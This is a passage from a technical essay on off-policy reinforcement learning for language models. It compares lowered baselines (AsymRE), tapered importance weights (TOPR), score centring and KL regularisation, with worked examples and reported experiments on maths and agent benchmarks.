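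In a single round, the expected reward tends to rise as V approaches a value somewhat below V^μ. No baseline yields a reward above about 0.89, well short of the best arm's. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone might seem to favour a high baseline.

As the baseline V rises, fewer arms survive, and from V^μ upwards only one is left. Just above V^μ, that arm earns less than the best arm that survives just below V^μ. With a slightly lower baseline, the better arm would have survived and later rounds could have found it.

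The experiment then runs for 40 rounds of 500 steps each. For every V below V^μ, each round improves on the one before, as the first part of the theorem predicts. For V at or above V^μ, the policy settles on one suboptimal arm in the first round and stays there. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 are both below V^μ, yet they lead to a lower final reward than baselines of 0.5 or less, as would be expected if V0 is below V^μ.

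The experiment illustrates the theorem well but is a weak independent test, because it uses the same tabular policy and exact updates as the proof, and the published results come from one random set of rewards. It also doesn't determine V0 for this bandit, because 500 steps may be too few for a round to reach its limit. An arm that would be eliminated under the theorem at V = 0.5 could still have enough probability after 500 steps to recover in later rounds.

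### Rounds that stop early

Language-model training also stops each round long before the policy reaches its limit. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such rounds for V = 0 and positive rewards. In this setting, training refreshes the behaviour policy every N gradient steps.

They prove that a tabular softmax policy with exact updates converges to the best response for any fixed N, if one response is uniquely best and the learning rate times the highest reward is below 4. This agrees with Arnal and colleagues' theorem, in which V = 0 is safe because it lies below every reward. The new result also covers unfinished rounds. The earlier proof doesn't cover them because an unfinished round doesn't multiply the ratio between two responses by the exact factor given above.

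Wang and colleagues instead track the gap d between the best reward and the policy's expected reward. They show that s steps at learning rate η reduce the gap by an amount of the order of

min(ηsd², d).

While the gap d is large, a long round closes a constant fraction of it, which matches the exponential convergence in Arnal and colleagues' theorem. As the gap shrinks, the updates shrink too, and N steps no longer bring the round close to its limit. Each step then reduces the gap by about ηd², the same order as in on-policy training, so the gap falls in proportion to 1/T for any N, where T is the total number of gradient steps. This rate is compatible with the theorem's exponential rate because the theorem counts completed rounds, and later rounds take more and more steps to complete.

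N therefore mainly affects the early phase of training. In a simulation with 100 arms, where the best arm starts with a probability of 0.9, the curves for different values of N mostly overlap. In another simulation, where the best arm starts at 0.7 and the learning rate is higher, runs with larger N fall behind at first and catch up later.

When the initial policy is poor, stale samples can make training much faster. Suppose there are K responses and the best one has a small initial probability x. On-policy training follows the steepest increase in expected reward, which at first comes from making the second-best response more common. This takes probability from all the other responses, and the best one's probability can fall to the order of x^(K−1). It then recovers very slowly, because the on-policy update to a response is proportional to its current probability. Wang and colleagues prove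 that on-policy training can need at least on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps.

When the behaviour policy μ is frozen, the best response is sampled at the same rate throughout the round, and at V = 0 the limit policy always gives it a higher probability than μ does. A round of about 1/x steps gets close enough to this limit to preserve much of the gain, so the total across rounds is on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) steps. For three responses and x = 0.001, this is about 7,000 steps, compared with a million, ignoring constant factors.

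Simulations agree with the proof. They use K = 10 or 100 arms, with a reward of 1 for the best arm, 0.7 for the second-best and 0.3 for the rest. The policy starts with a probability of 0.1/K on the best arm. The on-policy run improves quickly, then stays near the second-best arm for a long time. With N = 512, the policy improves steadily and ends close to the best arm. Changing the baseline would not have moved the on-policy run off its plateau.

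It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain in a language model. Wang and colleagues assume unlimited samples and leave finite samples and realistic training to future work. With eight samples per prompt, a response with probability 0.001 is absent from more than 99 per cent of groups, and training can't reinforce a response that the frozen policy never samples. Their algorithm also draws a new batch from the frozen policy at every step, so the result doesn't cover repeated training on the same samples.

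The advantage also depends on the low baseline. In the three-response example, on-policy training eventually finds the excellent response at any baseline, but long rounds at V = 0.45 eliminate it. Stopping those rounds early helps little, because after 500 steps with a learning rate of 1, the excellent response already has a probability below one in a million. Later rounds at the same baseline would raise that probability, but doubling it would take more than a million further steps.

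## The case that a lowered baseline is added imitation

Arnal and colleagues lower the baseline because they expect a model to learn more from another policy's successes than from its failures. But lowering the baseline is the same as adding supervised fine-tuning on everything the behaviour policy wrote, including its failures. The benefit may therefore come from keeping the model close to that data, even if the model learns no more from successes than from failures.

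The split takes one line. Write V as V^μ + δV, with a negative shift δV. The AsymRE update is then

E_μ[∇log π(y)(r(y) − V^μ)] + |δV| E_μ[∇log π(y)].

The first term is off-policy REINFORCE with the behaviour reward as its baseline. The second is |δV| times the SFT update on the behaviour policy's samples. This update doesn't depend on the reward, so it reinforces wrong answers as strongly as right ones.

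Suppose two of eight responses to a prompt are correct and rewards are 0 and 1. With the group mean of 0.25 as the baseline, each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure has a weight of −0.25. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights to 0.85 and −0.15. This puts more emphasis on successes and less on failures, but it is also equivalent to adding 0.1 of weight for imitating every response. The eight responses gain 0.8 in total, of which 0.6 goes to the six wrong ones.

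Fine-tuning on successes alone also fits this description. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 is a shift of −V^μ, which adds just enough imitation of failures to cancel the penalty on them.

### A pull that grows with drift

For a table of logits, the expected push on a response becomes

μ(y)(r(y) − V^μ) + |δV|(μ(y) − π(y)).

The first part stays constant during a round. The second is zero just after a refresh, when π equals μ, and grows as the current policy drifts away from μ.

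In the three-response example, the constant part of the push is 0.048 for the excellent response, 0.108 for the decent one and −0.156 for the worthless one. Suppose training has moved the policy to (0.05, 0.94, 0.01). Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.005, −0.034 and 0.029, and the decent response still gains relative to the excellent one. Lowering it by 0.52, to 0, adds 0.026, −0.177 and 0.151. The total push is then 0.074 on the excellent response and −0.069 on the decent one, so the excellent response recovers.

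The extra term in the objective is −|δV| times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from π, E_μ[log(μ(y)/π(y))], plus a constant. Ordinary KL regularisation averages over π instead. The penalty here grows without limit as π's probability of a response that μ still produces approaches zero, so it protects variety. But the reward term also grows without limit as π's probability of a response that earns less than V^μ approaches zero. The penalty outweighs that gain for every response only if V is below all the rewards, in which case the limit policy keeps full support.

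Whether a baseline adds imitation depends on which baseline it is compared with. Le Roux and colleagues compare it with zero. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the behaviour policy μ has an expected reward V^μ of 0.5, a baseline of 0.4 then amounts to fine-tuning on successes plus a push of strength 0.4 away from μ. Compared with a baseline of V^μ, it adds a pull of strength 0.1 towards μ. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful here because developers would otherwise use the group mean as the baseline.

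### REINFORCE plus a regulariser

Yao and colleagues arrive at the same split after deriving group-mean REINFORCE without assuming anything about which policy wrote the responses. They start from the policy that maximises expected reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the current policy π_t. That policy is proportional to π_t(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Taking logarithms shows that the quantity

r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_t(y))

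must be the same for every response. One can train towards this condition by penalising squared differences in the quantity between pairs of sampled responses, whoever wrote them. At the first gradient step π still equals π_t, so the log ratio is zero and the gradient reduces to the familiar sum of (r − group mean)∇log π(y). The algorithm then discards this loss and starts again from the new policy.

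The derivation gives a reason why group-mean REINFORCE can make sense on stale data, but it doesn't prove that the method works. The condition covers all responses, while the loss covers only the sampled ones, and the algorithm takes only one step on that loss. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of improvement or convergence. They also give a counterexample with three actions. The rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the behaviour policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The pushes on the actions are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042, so the policy settles on the second-best action. They conclude that off-policy REINFORCE needs a regulariser, better-chosen data or both, and they classify AsymRE as REINFORCE with a regulariser.

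We can know that lowering the baseline helps without knowing how far to lower it. In the paper's example, V^μ is 0.58, and by the limit-policy formula the best action survives only if the baseline V is below 0.4. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 from V^μ, to 0.48, would still lose the best action.

They put Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD), a method from the team that trains the Kimi language models, in the same class. OPMD adds a squared penalty on log(π(y)/μ(y)) to the group-mean loss, which turns each response's advantage into

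r(y) − group mean − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)).

AsymRE gives every response the same bonus, |δV|, whereas OPMD gives a bonus only to responses that the current policy has made less likely and penalizes those it has made more likely. At τ = 0.1, a response gains 0.069 if its probability has halved and loses 0.069 if it has doubled. Just after a refresh, OPMD's correction is zero for each sample, while AsymRE's is zero only on average and so adds some noise to a finite batch.

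OPMD also uses a lowered baseline. The baseline in its derivation is τ times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ), which the Kimi team replaced with the group mean, a good approximation when τ is large. The group mean is never higher than the original baseline. With half the responses correct and τ = 1, the original baseline is 0.62 and the group mean is 0.5.

If lowering the baseline acts as a regulariser, it encourages imitation of all responses equally, whatever their reward. Yao and colleagues show that multiplying each response's term by a weight that rises with reward also produces REINFORCE plus imitation, but the imitation then favours better responses. They cite earlier work on offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset, where favouring better examples was sometimes more effective than copying everything.

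### Updates that leave the optimal policy in place

Cao and colleagues provide the guarantees that Yao and colleagues lack, though for a modified algorithm. They call an off-policy update consistent if it is zero at the optimal policy, so a model that reaches this policy stays there. For plain expected reward, consistency requires importance weights. With KL regularisation of strength β towards a reference policy, the update is consistent without these weights if the baseline at the optimum equals the best achievable value of the regularised objective. The group mean of the penalised rewards meets this condition.

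The reason is the condition that Yao and colleagues use. The optimal regularised policy π\* is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so the penalised reward r(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. In the three-response example, let the reference policy be (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and β be 0.2. The optimal policy is then about (0.42, 0.57, 0.01), and the penalised rewards are

- excellent: 1 − 0.2 log(0.424/0.1) = 0.711
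- decent: 0.7 − 0.2 log(0.568/0.6) = 0.711
- worthless: 0 − 0.2 log(0.0086/0.3) = 0.711.

Whichever policy supplies the samples, their mean is 0.711 and every advantage is zero. Without the KL penalty, no constant baseline achieves this.

Cao and colleagues show that this update is proportional to the gradient of the variance of the penalised reward under μ. Away from the optimum, it is not the gradient of expected reward. Training reduces the variance, so it is a kind of regression that fits β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The squared differences in the derivation by Yao and colleagues measure the same variance. Yao and colleagues reset the reference to the current policy at every step, which removes the KL term from the update, while Cao and colleagues keep the reference fixed, so the term stays.

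### Caution about responses the data barely cover

A regression constrains the model only where there are data. Suppose the model halves the probability of every sampled response. Each penalised reward rises by β log 2, so their differences and variance stay the same. The freed probability can go to responses that nobody has scored, without changing the loss.

The guarantee for the unshifted update therefore assumes all-policy coverage: the data must cover the responses of every policy the model could represent. The bound on the model's regret, its shortfall from the optimal regularised objective, grows roughly with √((1 + C)/n), where n is the number of prompts and C measures how far the worst-covered policy is from μ. C could be extremely large for a language model, which can represent policies that produce almost any text.

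With a lowered baseline, halving the probabilities of the sampled responses no longer leaves the objective unchanged, because the SFT term adds a penalty of |δV| log 2 per sample. The same term is why, in the plain logit update, a baseline below V^μ lowers the logits of responses absent from the samples.

Offline reinforcement learning has a general name for this kind of caution, pessimism. Cao and colleagues make the connection by proving that the shifted update solves a game. For any policy the model might choose, an adversary picks the reward model under which that policy compares worst with μ, and pays a price η for disagreeing with the observed rewards. Where data are plentiful, disagreement is expensive and the adversary can change little. Where they are thin, it can assign low rewards almost freely. The best policy against such an adversary avoids responses that the data barely cover.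 With m responses per prompt, the price corresponds to a shift of

|δV| = (m − 1)/(2mη),

so a smaller shift expresses more confidence in the data.

With the shift, single-policy coverage is enough, meaning that the data need to cover only the comparison policy well. The bound on the model's shortfall from any comparison policy has one term for how well the data cover that policy and another for the size of the policy class, and their sum shrinks as 1/√n. The model is thus guaranteed to do nearly as well as any of the policies that the data cover well, whether or not the optimal policy is among them.

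Cao and colleagues check this on a binary tree with six steps and 64 paths, where one action at each step earns 1 and the other −1. The behaviour policy takes the better action 97 per cent of the time. They train on 128 groups of eight samples and compute the regret exactly:

| Baseline shift | Median regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 |
| −0.0039 | 0.0027 |
| −0.0387 (from their theorem) | 0.0002 |
| −0.309 | 0.0041 |
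| pure imitation | 0.057 |

On each path, the policy trained without a shift took an average of 0.85 actions that never appeared in the data. In a related test, regret without a shift stayed near 1.5 as the data grew to a million groups. Even a shift one tenth of the recommended size removed most of the problem.

Imitation works well in this setting because the behaviour policy is already close to optimal. Copying it gives a regret 24 times lower than the unshifted update does. The shift's advantage narrows when the data are more varied. When the behaviour policy takes the worse action 30 per cent of the time and the KL penalty is somewhat stronger, the shift lowers the median regret from 0.012 to 0.005. When Cao and colleagues choose a KL penalty so strong that the optimal policy often takes actions missing from the data, the shift barely lowers the regret, from 0.78 to 0.77.

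### Conditions on the guarantee

These theorems are about a variant of AsymRE. Arnal and colleagues study the plain reward, while Cao and colleagues add the KL term but keep the name. Without that term, the group-mean update is inconsistent for fixed data and the link to variance no longer holds.

Transitions must also be deterministic, meaning that an action fully determines the next state. A model that writes an answer by itself satisfies this, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. If an agent queries a live website, however, randomness in the site's reply makes the penalised reward constant only on average, so the optimal policy is generally no longer a resting point.

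The closure assumption is harder to meet. For any two policies in the class, the class must also contain their geometric mixtures, the distributions over whole responses proportional to π₁(y)^α π₂(y)^(1−α). This holds for some simple models that make a single choice, but it may fail for models that write token by token, because calculating the mixture's probability for the next token involves summing over all possible continuations. Cao and colleagues leave removing the assumption as an open problem. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the optimal policy, that log-probability ratios are bounded and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

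Finally, the shift must shrink as the number of prompts n grows. The theorem sets η to √n, so |δV| is (m − 1)/(2m√n). With 8 responses per prompt and 10,000 prompts, this is 7/1,600, or about 0.004. Arnal and colleagues used a constant shift of −0.1 in their language-model runs, which is more than 20 times as large. The formula gives a shift of that size only when there are about 19 prompts.

This gap is weaker evidence against a shift of −0.1 than it looks, because the constant in the formula comes from choosing η = √n, which gives the right rate but isn't the best choice. In the proof, one part of the bound falls as η rises and another grows. Balancing the two gives a shift that still shrinks as 1/√n but is larger for a bigger policy class, and a language model's class is enormous. The difference in reward scales, however, makes the gap wider. In the theorem each step can earn up to 1,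 so the total can reach the number of steps, and 0.004 is an even smaller fraction of that total than of the single reward a maths problem usually brings for the whole response. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the shift should change with the amount of data than to its size in a particular run.

### A fixed behaviour policy and a refreshed one

The inconsistency result is compatible with the improvement theorem, under which repeated rounds of the unregularised update can reach the best response. Cao and colleagues hold μ fixed, while the theorem assumes μ is replaced after every round.

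The three-response example shows both at V = 0. If the current policy always gives the excellent response while μ is still (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the push is −0.42 on the excellent response and 0.42 on the decent one. Training then moves the policy away from the best one and towards that round's limit, (0.19, 0.81, 0), so the update is inconsistent. But the next round uses this limit as its behaviour policy, and that round's limit gives the excellent response even more often. Once μ gives only the excellent response, all the samples earn the same reward and the update pulls the model towards the policy it already has, so the best policy stays in place.

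Refreshing μ also weakens the case for shrinking the shift. With the KL term included, a constant shift changes the update at the optimal policy π\* by |δV|(μ − π\*). For a fixed dataset this is a permanent bias towards μ, which is why the theorem requires the shift to vanish as n grows. If μ is refreshed and reaches π\*, the bias is zero for a shift of any size. This doesn't prove that training reaches π\*, and Cao and colleagues do not analyse refreshed data. But it suggests that a constant shift mainly slows delayed-update training, which is consistent with the improvement theorem, where progress is slow at very low baselines.

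### Imitation or more informative successes

The imitation account accepts the method's equations but disputes the explanation of why it works. Arnal and colleagues attribute the benefit of a low baseline to another policy's failures being less informative, and others have repeated this explanation in terms of successes. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which uses AsymRE with a constant of 0.5 as a comparison method, describes the lowered baseline as giving positive samples larger relative advantages. On the imitation account, a stale failure may be perfectly informative, but unrestrained updates on old data move the model to where the data can't correct it, so any pull back towards the data would help.

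Yao and colleagues describe their reading as substantially different from the original rationale in one place and as complementary to it in another. "Complementary" fits the algebra better, because both lead to the same update. Comparing AsymRE at several baselines therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They do lead to different algorithms. If restraint is what matters, a penalty that ignores rewards, such as OPMD's, should work about as well as a lowered baseline. If the information in successes is what matters, such a penalty should work less well than a lowered baseline, and giving extra weight only to successes should be enough.

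Hard prompts would provide a sharper test. As shown earlier, a shift of −0.1 gives failures a small positive weight on prompts that the behaviour policy rarely solves. Arnal and colleagues' intuition gives no reason for these positive weights, so setting them to zero should do no harm and might help. On the imitation account, setting them to zero removes most of what keeps the model close to the behaviour policy on these prompts, because successes are too rare to keep it there.

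## The case for reweighting stale samples

A lowered baseline treats a stale failure the same way whether the current policy still makes that mistake or has stopped making it. The alternative is to weight each sample by how likely the current policy is to repeat it, which importance weights do exactly.

### What exact weights restore

Weighting each response y by w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) makes the baseline's expected contribution zero, as shown earlier. The expected update is then the on-policy gradient for every baseline V, so there is no critical value and no need to estimate V^μ. The only requirement is that the behaviour policy μ gives nonzero probability to every response the current policy π can produce.

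Reweighting increases variance, which wastes much of the stale data. The effective sample size of a batch, as a fraction of its actual size, is the squared mean of its weights divided by the mean of their squares. This fraction is 1 when all the weights are equal and falls when a few of them dominate. Suppose the ratio at each token has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean square is then 1.01, and over a 1,000-token response these mean squares multiply to about 21,000, the same value the ratio reached in the earlier example. By this measure, 21,000 stale responses are worth about one fresh one.

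Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product of ratios. But Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that this targets a different objective. It corrects the choice of the token, while the text before and after it still comes from the behaviour policy μ. The result is the gradient of an approximation to the expected reward, and the approximation is reliable only near μ. The baseline is harmless with per-token ratios too, provided they are not capped.

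In practice almost everyone caps them, and the cancellation then fails. Le Roux and colleagues work out what remains when the cap is C. The baseline contributes

V · E_μ[(w(y) − min(w(y), C))∇log π(y)],

which involves only responses whose weight exceeds the cap. A positive baseline pushes these responses up further, and a negative one holds them back. How much the baseline matters therefore depends on how far the policy has drifted past the cap.

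Exact weights also restore the weaknesses of on-policy training. A correct answer that the current policy has almost abandoned gets a weight near zero, so its probability recovers slowly. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, on-policy runs got stuck on a plateau for this reason, and runs on frozen samples avoided it. It would be better to reweight only the failures.

### Failures whose push never fades

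Failures need the correction more than successes do because the frozen policy keeps supplying failures and log π(y) can fall without limit. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) saw the resulting instability when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with samples from a policy they never updated. They compared three ways of scoring the samples, and training was stable only with scores of 1 and 0, which give no response a negative weight.

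A correction removes the problem only if it lets the weight on failures fall all the way to zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is unbounded if this weight has any floor above zero. With a floor of 0.01, a rare failure contributes −0.01 log π(y) times the size of its advantage, and this term grows without limit as the failure becomes rarer. Lowering the baseline doesn't bring the weight to zero until the baseline reaches the lowest reward, and at that point the model no longer learns anything from the lowest-scoring responses.

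### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

The rule that Le Roux and colleagues propose, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the behaviour policy and record the probability of each.
2. Compute each response's advantage, r(y) − V.
3. If the advantage is positive, give the response an importance weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning.
4. If it is negative, use π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1.

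A failure gets its full negative weight if the current policy is at least as likely to produce it as the behaviour policy was. If the current policy is less likely to produce it, the weight shrinks in proportion, as it would in on-policy training. Capping the ratio of the two probabilities at 1 prevents one failure with a huge ratio from dominating an update.

AsymRE and TOPR are asymmetric in different ways. AsymRE changes the weight of every sample by the same constant, however far the policy has moved, whereas TOPR changes only the weights of failures, and only as the policy drifts. The table gives the weights on a success and a failure for a prompt with rewards of 0 and 1 and a group mean of 0.25.

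| π(y)/μ(y) | Full importance weights | TOPR | AsymRE, shift of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 / −0.5 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.85 / −0.15 |
| 1 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.85 / −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 / −0.025 | 0.75 / −0.025 | 0.85 / −0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 / −0.0025 | 0.75 / −0.0025 | 0.85 / −0.15 |

TOPR is harsher on failures at first and gentler once a failure has lost 40 per cent of its probability.

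In the tabular setting, the taper removes the critical value. As failures become rare, their total weight also shrinks, so in the limit they deduct nothing from the successes. With rewards of 0 and 1 and any V in [0, 1), the policy converges to the behaviour policy restricted to correct responses, in their original proportions. AsymRE reaches the same limit only at V = 0.

The difference is clearer with graded rewards. In the three-response example with V = 0.52, AsymRE keeps only the decent response, for an expected reward of 0.70. TOPR ends with probabilities of 0.31 on the excellent response and 0.69 on the decent one, for an expected reward of 0.79. At V = 0.9, only the excellent response has a positive advantage, and TOPR converges to it, whereas AsymRE starting from the behaviour policy ends at the decent one. A baseline above V^μ is dangerous for AsymRE, but in this example it is safe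 and even useful for TOPR.

These limits assume exact updates and unlimited steps. The taper is also abrupt for long responses, because the ratio is a product over all the tokens in the response. Le Roux and colleagues allow up to 512 tokens. If each token in a 512-token failure becomes 1 per cent less likely, the failure's weight falls to 0.006, so TOPR almost stops training on a failure soon after the model starts to unlearn it. Experiments are needed to tell whether that is too soon.

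### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues test TOPR on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (high-school competitions). For GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. The model then trains on all of them in a single pass, without fresh samples or KL regularisation. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, with no baseline.

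Plain off-policy REINFORCE improves at first and then collapses, and by the end most of its solutions contain no readable answer. PPO, which clips ratios as GRPO does, makes little progress because most samples soon fall outside its clipping range. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, does better but still performs much worse than TOPR. Training on correct solutions alone is stable but much less accurate than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubles the base model's accuracy.

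Plain REINFORCE collapsed with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline. This setup is equivalent, up to a factor of two, to rewards of 1 and 0 with V = 0.5 on every prompt. About two-thirds of the training solutions were correct, so this baseline was below the average reward. But it was above V^μ on every problem that the model usually fails, and the theory of AsymRE predicts trouble there.

The experiments support the taper on failures more clearly than the other parts of the rule. Uncapped importance weights perform as well as TOPR in the standard set-up, although their gradients grow as training becomes more off-policy. Le Roux and colleagues expose the difference by raising the share of failures to 60 per cent and loosening the limit on gradient size a hundredfold. TOPR still improves on the base model, but the uncapped version increases the share of bad solutions from 12 per cent before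 training to 31 per cent. Applying the capped ratio to successes as well gives a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR but does worse when successes are scarce. The model then tends to lower the probability of nearly everything in the data, and only a fixed weight lets the successes regain probability.

The advantage persists over several rounds. The best variant on GSM8K samples 64 solutions per problem, keeps one correct solution and fills the rest of the batch with failures. It reaches 79.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for uniform sampling. This variant helps less in the early rounds on MATH, when correct solutions are still rare. Le Roux and colleagues also train an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions. Its accuracy rises from 32.6 to 70.9 per cent, and the share of unreadable verdicts falls from 34.2 to 0.9 per cent.

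### A baseline above the average reward

Although the taper removes the baseline's effect on the tabular limit, Le Roux and colleagues find that the baseline still matters a great deal in practice. They describe it by the effective share of positive examples, which is the successes' share of the total weight before any tapering. If a fraction p of the responses is correct and rewards are 0 and 1, this share is

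p(1 − V) / [p(1 − V) + (1 − p)V].

When the baseline V equals the success rate p, the effective share of correct solutions is exactly one half. One experiment uses two sets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions, one 10 per cent correct and the other 50 per cent, and varies the baseline to obtain effective shares from 1 to 100 per cent. Accuracy peaks at a share of about 10 to 20 per cent for both sets and falls markedly above 50 per cent. The best share is about the same on MATH.

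When the result is converted back into baselines, the best V for failures with tapered weights is well above the average reward, whereas AsymRE favours a V below it. For the half-correct set, the best V is between 0.8 and 0.9, while the average reward is 0.5. For the set with 10 per cent correct, the best V is between about 0.3 and 0.5, while the average is 0.1.

This does not show that an untapered update would work with such a baseline. It also does not show that each prompt's baseline should exceed its own group mean, because Le Roux and colleagues use one baseline for all prompts. Raising that baseline moves weight towards hard problems, where most of the failures are, and they offer this as one reason for the gain. Changing the mix of samples directly also works slightly but consistently better than adjusting the baseline to get the same effective mix.

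### Letting the batch set the cap

TOPR's cap is fixed at 1. Fakoor and colleagues instead compute the cap from each batch, using an older method called P3O. The cap is the effective sample size e of the batch's token ratios. It applies to every token's weight, and they add a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy with strength 1 − e. If all the ratios are 1, e is 1 and the update is the same as GRPO's.

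Suppose nine tokens have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 10. The mean is 1.9, the mean square is 10.9 and e is 0.33. All ten tokens get a weight of 0.33, and the penalty's strength is 0.67. So when the mismatch is severe, this method hardly reweights the tokens relative to one another. It takes a smaller uncorrected step and adds a penalty, which is close to the approach that follows from the imitation account of AsymRE.

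The main advantage is that developers don't have to tune a clipping range. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO ends with a training reward of 0.196, 0.467 or 0.514 depending on its clipping range, and P3O reaches 0.510 without one. Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small gap between P3O and the best GRPO run means little.

Any reweighting can fail if the recorded probabilities are wrong, as another test shows. The test samples responses at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, but the software records the probabilities from before this change. The ratios therefore don't reflect the mismatch, and both GRPO and P3O collapse. When the temperature is 1.2 and the probabilities are recorded the same way, only GRPO collapses.

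### Balancing the two sides without behaviour probabilities

Recording the right probabilities is a burden in asynchronous training, because the system must store the probability of every token in each response and track which version of the model wrote the response. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, try to stabilise training using only the current policy's probabilities.

The argument for reweighting starts from S(y), the average negative log-probability per token, which grows as a response y becomes less likely under the current policy. Advantages computed with a group-mean baseline sum to zero within each group, but the loss multiplies each one by S(y). If stale failures have become unlikely, their S(y) is large, and the terms with negative advantages outweigh those with positive advantages.

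Their simplest remedy, SPO, multiplies negative advantages by a constant α between 0 and 1, and they report that it makes training substantially more stable. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is a lowered baseline in another form. For a success rate p, the weights are the same, up to a common factor, as with

V = αp/(1 − p + αp).

At α = 0.8, the shift is −0.056 on a prompt the behaviour policy solves half the time and −0.010 on one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Unlike a constant shift, this shift never gives failures a positive weight on hard prompts.

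ASymPO replaces α with 1/S(y) and holds it constant when computing the gradient. Each response then contributes its advantage to the loss, so the contributions from successes and failures sum to zero. This balance holds almost by definition, and a zero total loss doesn't by itself make the updates stable. The weighting is useful because a failure has less influence on the gradient as it becomes less likely.

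A failure loses influence much more slowly under ASymPO than under TOPR. If the typical token probability in a failure falls from 0.5 to 0.05, S rises from 0.69 to 3.0 and the failure's weight falls by a factor of 4.3. Under TOPR, the same drop would reduce the weight of a ten-token failure to a ten-billionth. Dividing by S amounts to following the gradient of log S. Because log S has no upper limit, ASymPO slows the push on failures without ending it. ASymPO also reduces the weight of unlikely successes, which TOPR is designed to protect. The main reason to use ASymPO is its simpler infrastructure.

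### When a correction is needed

Developers can also avoid much of the problem by discarding very stale data. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source model that works as an agent in software environments. The training system discards any sample begun more than a set number of policy versions ago. This keeps the ratios closer to 1 but wastes responses, and generating responses often accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of such training.

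Marek and Ryabinin suggest that the need for correction depends on how fast a specific error accumulates. At any point in a response, they split the expected update into two parts. If V_h is the expected reward given the text so far, the update for the next token is

(V_h − V) · E_μ[∇log π] + Cov_μ(r, ∇log π).

The covariance reflects which tokens lead to reward. The first part, called drift, pulls the model towards the behaviour policy or pushes it away, regardless of how good the next token is. Lowering the baseline by |δV| adds |δV| · E_μ[∇log π] to the drift, which is the same imitation term applied token by token. Using the group mean as the baseline doesn't remove drift, because V_h is above the mean after a promising start and below it after a mistake.

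Whether this pull towards the behaviour policy is harmful depends on where that policy comes from. If the policy is fixed, the pull is harmless, since training converges to a copy of it. But if the behaviour policy is a slightly distorted copy of the current one, refreshed after every step, the target moves with the model and the distortion compounds. When Marek and Ryabinin added a small fixed error to the sampling model's weights, scores of 1 and 0 were the least stable choice, the reverse of the result with frozen samples. Lowering the baseline to cope with numerical mismatch may therefore make training less stable, although they did not test lowered baselines directly.

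Their remedy, score centring, subtracts E_μ[∇log π] from each token's gradient. This expectation is a sum over the next token only, so a computer can evaluate it, and storing the 128 most likely tokens is enough. The baseline then no longer affects the expected update, without the need for importance weights.

In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trains on samples from increasingly low-precision copies of itself. With 8-bit samples, even the uncorrected update stays stable for 800 steps and reaches a training accuracy of 58 per cent. With somewhat coarser arithmetic, it collapses within 200 steps, while score centring reaches 52 per cent and capped token weights reach 51. At the coarsest setting, centring reaches 30 per cent, capped weights 12 and every other method under 5. The mismatches are deliberately severe, to stand in for longer training with milder ones.

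Score centring copes less well with staleness. When a smaller model trains on samples from a policy refreshed every 64 steps, centring works best with capped weights, because the covariance still reflects the behaviour policy. Han and Hu reach a compatible conclusion from theory. The group mean already does the centring when weights apply to whole responses, even if they are capped, but it leaves a bias when capped weights apply to single tokens, so centring is needed in that case. The baseline then only has to reduce noise, as in on-policy training. Han and Hu expect the least noisy baseline to be above the average reward, because longer responses have larger gradients and tend to earn more.

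*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that centring can still fail if the current policy moves far from the behaviour policy. A token's estimated value depends on how the behaviour policy would have continued, and the current policy may continue differently. The paper therefore adds a KL penalty towards the behaviour policy. Centring with this penalty and capped weights raises the average score on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool use, by 14.3 per cent over centring without the penalty. On the game BabyAI, this method scores 9.9 times as high as the strongest competing method. The penalty replaces the pull towards the behaviour policy that centring removed from the baseline, but developers can set its strength separately from the rewards.

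## The case for learning more from failures

Lowering the baseline shifts weight from failures to successes, and tapering the weight lets the model stop learning from a failure once that failure has become unlikely. Other researchers want most of the update to come from failures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides their best-known evidence, that a model can get much better at maths without training on any correct answers.

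### Training on successes or failures alone

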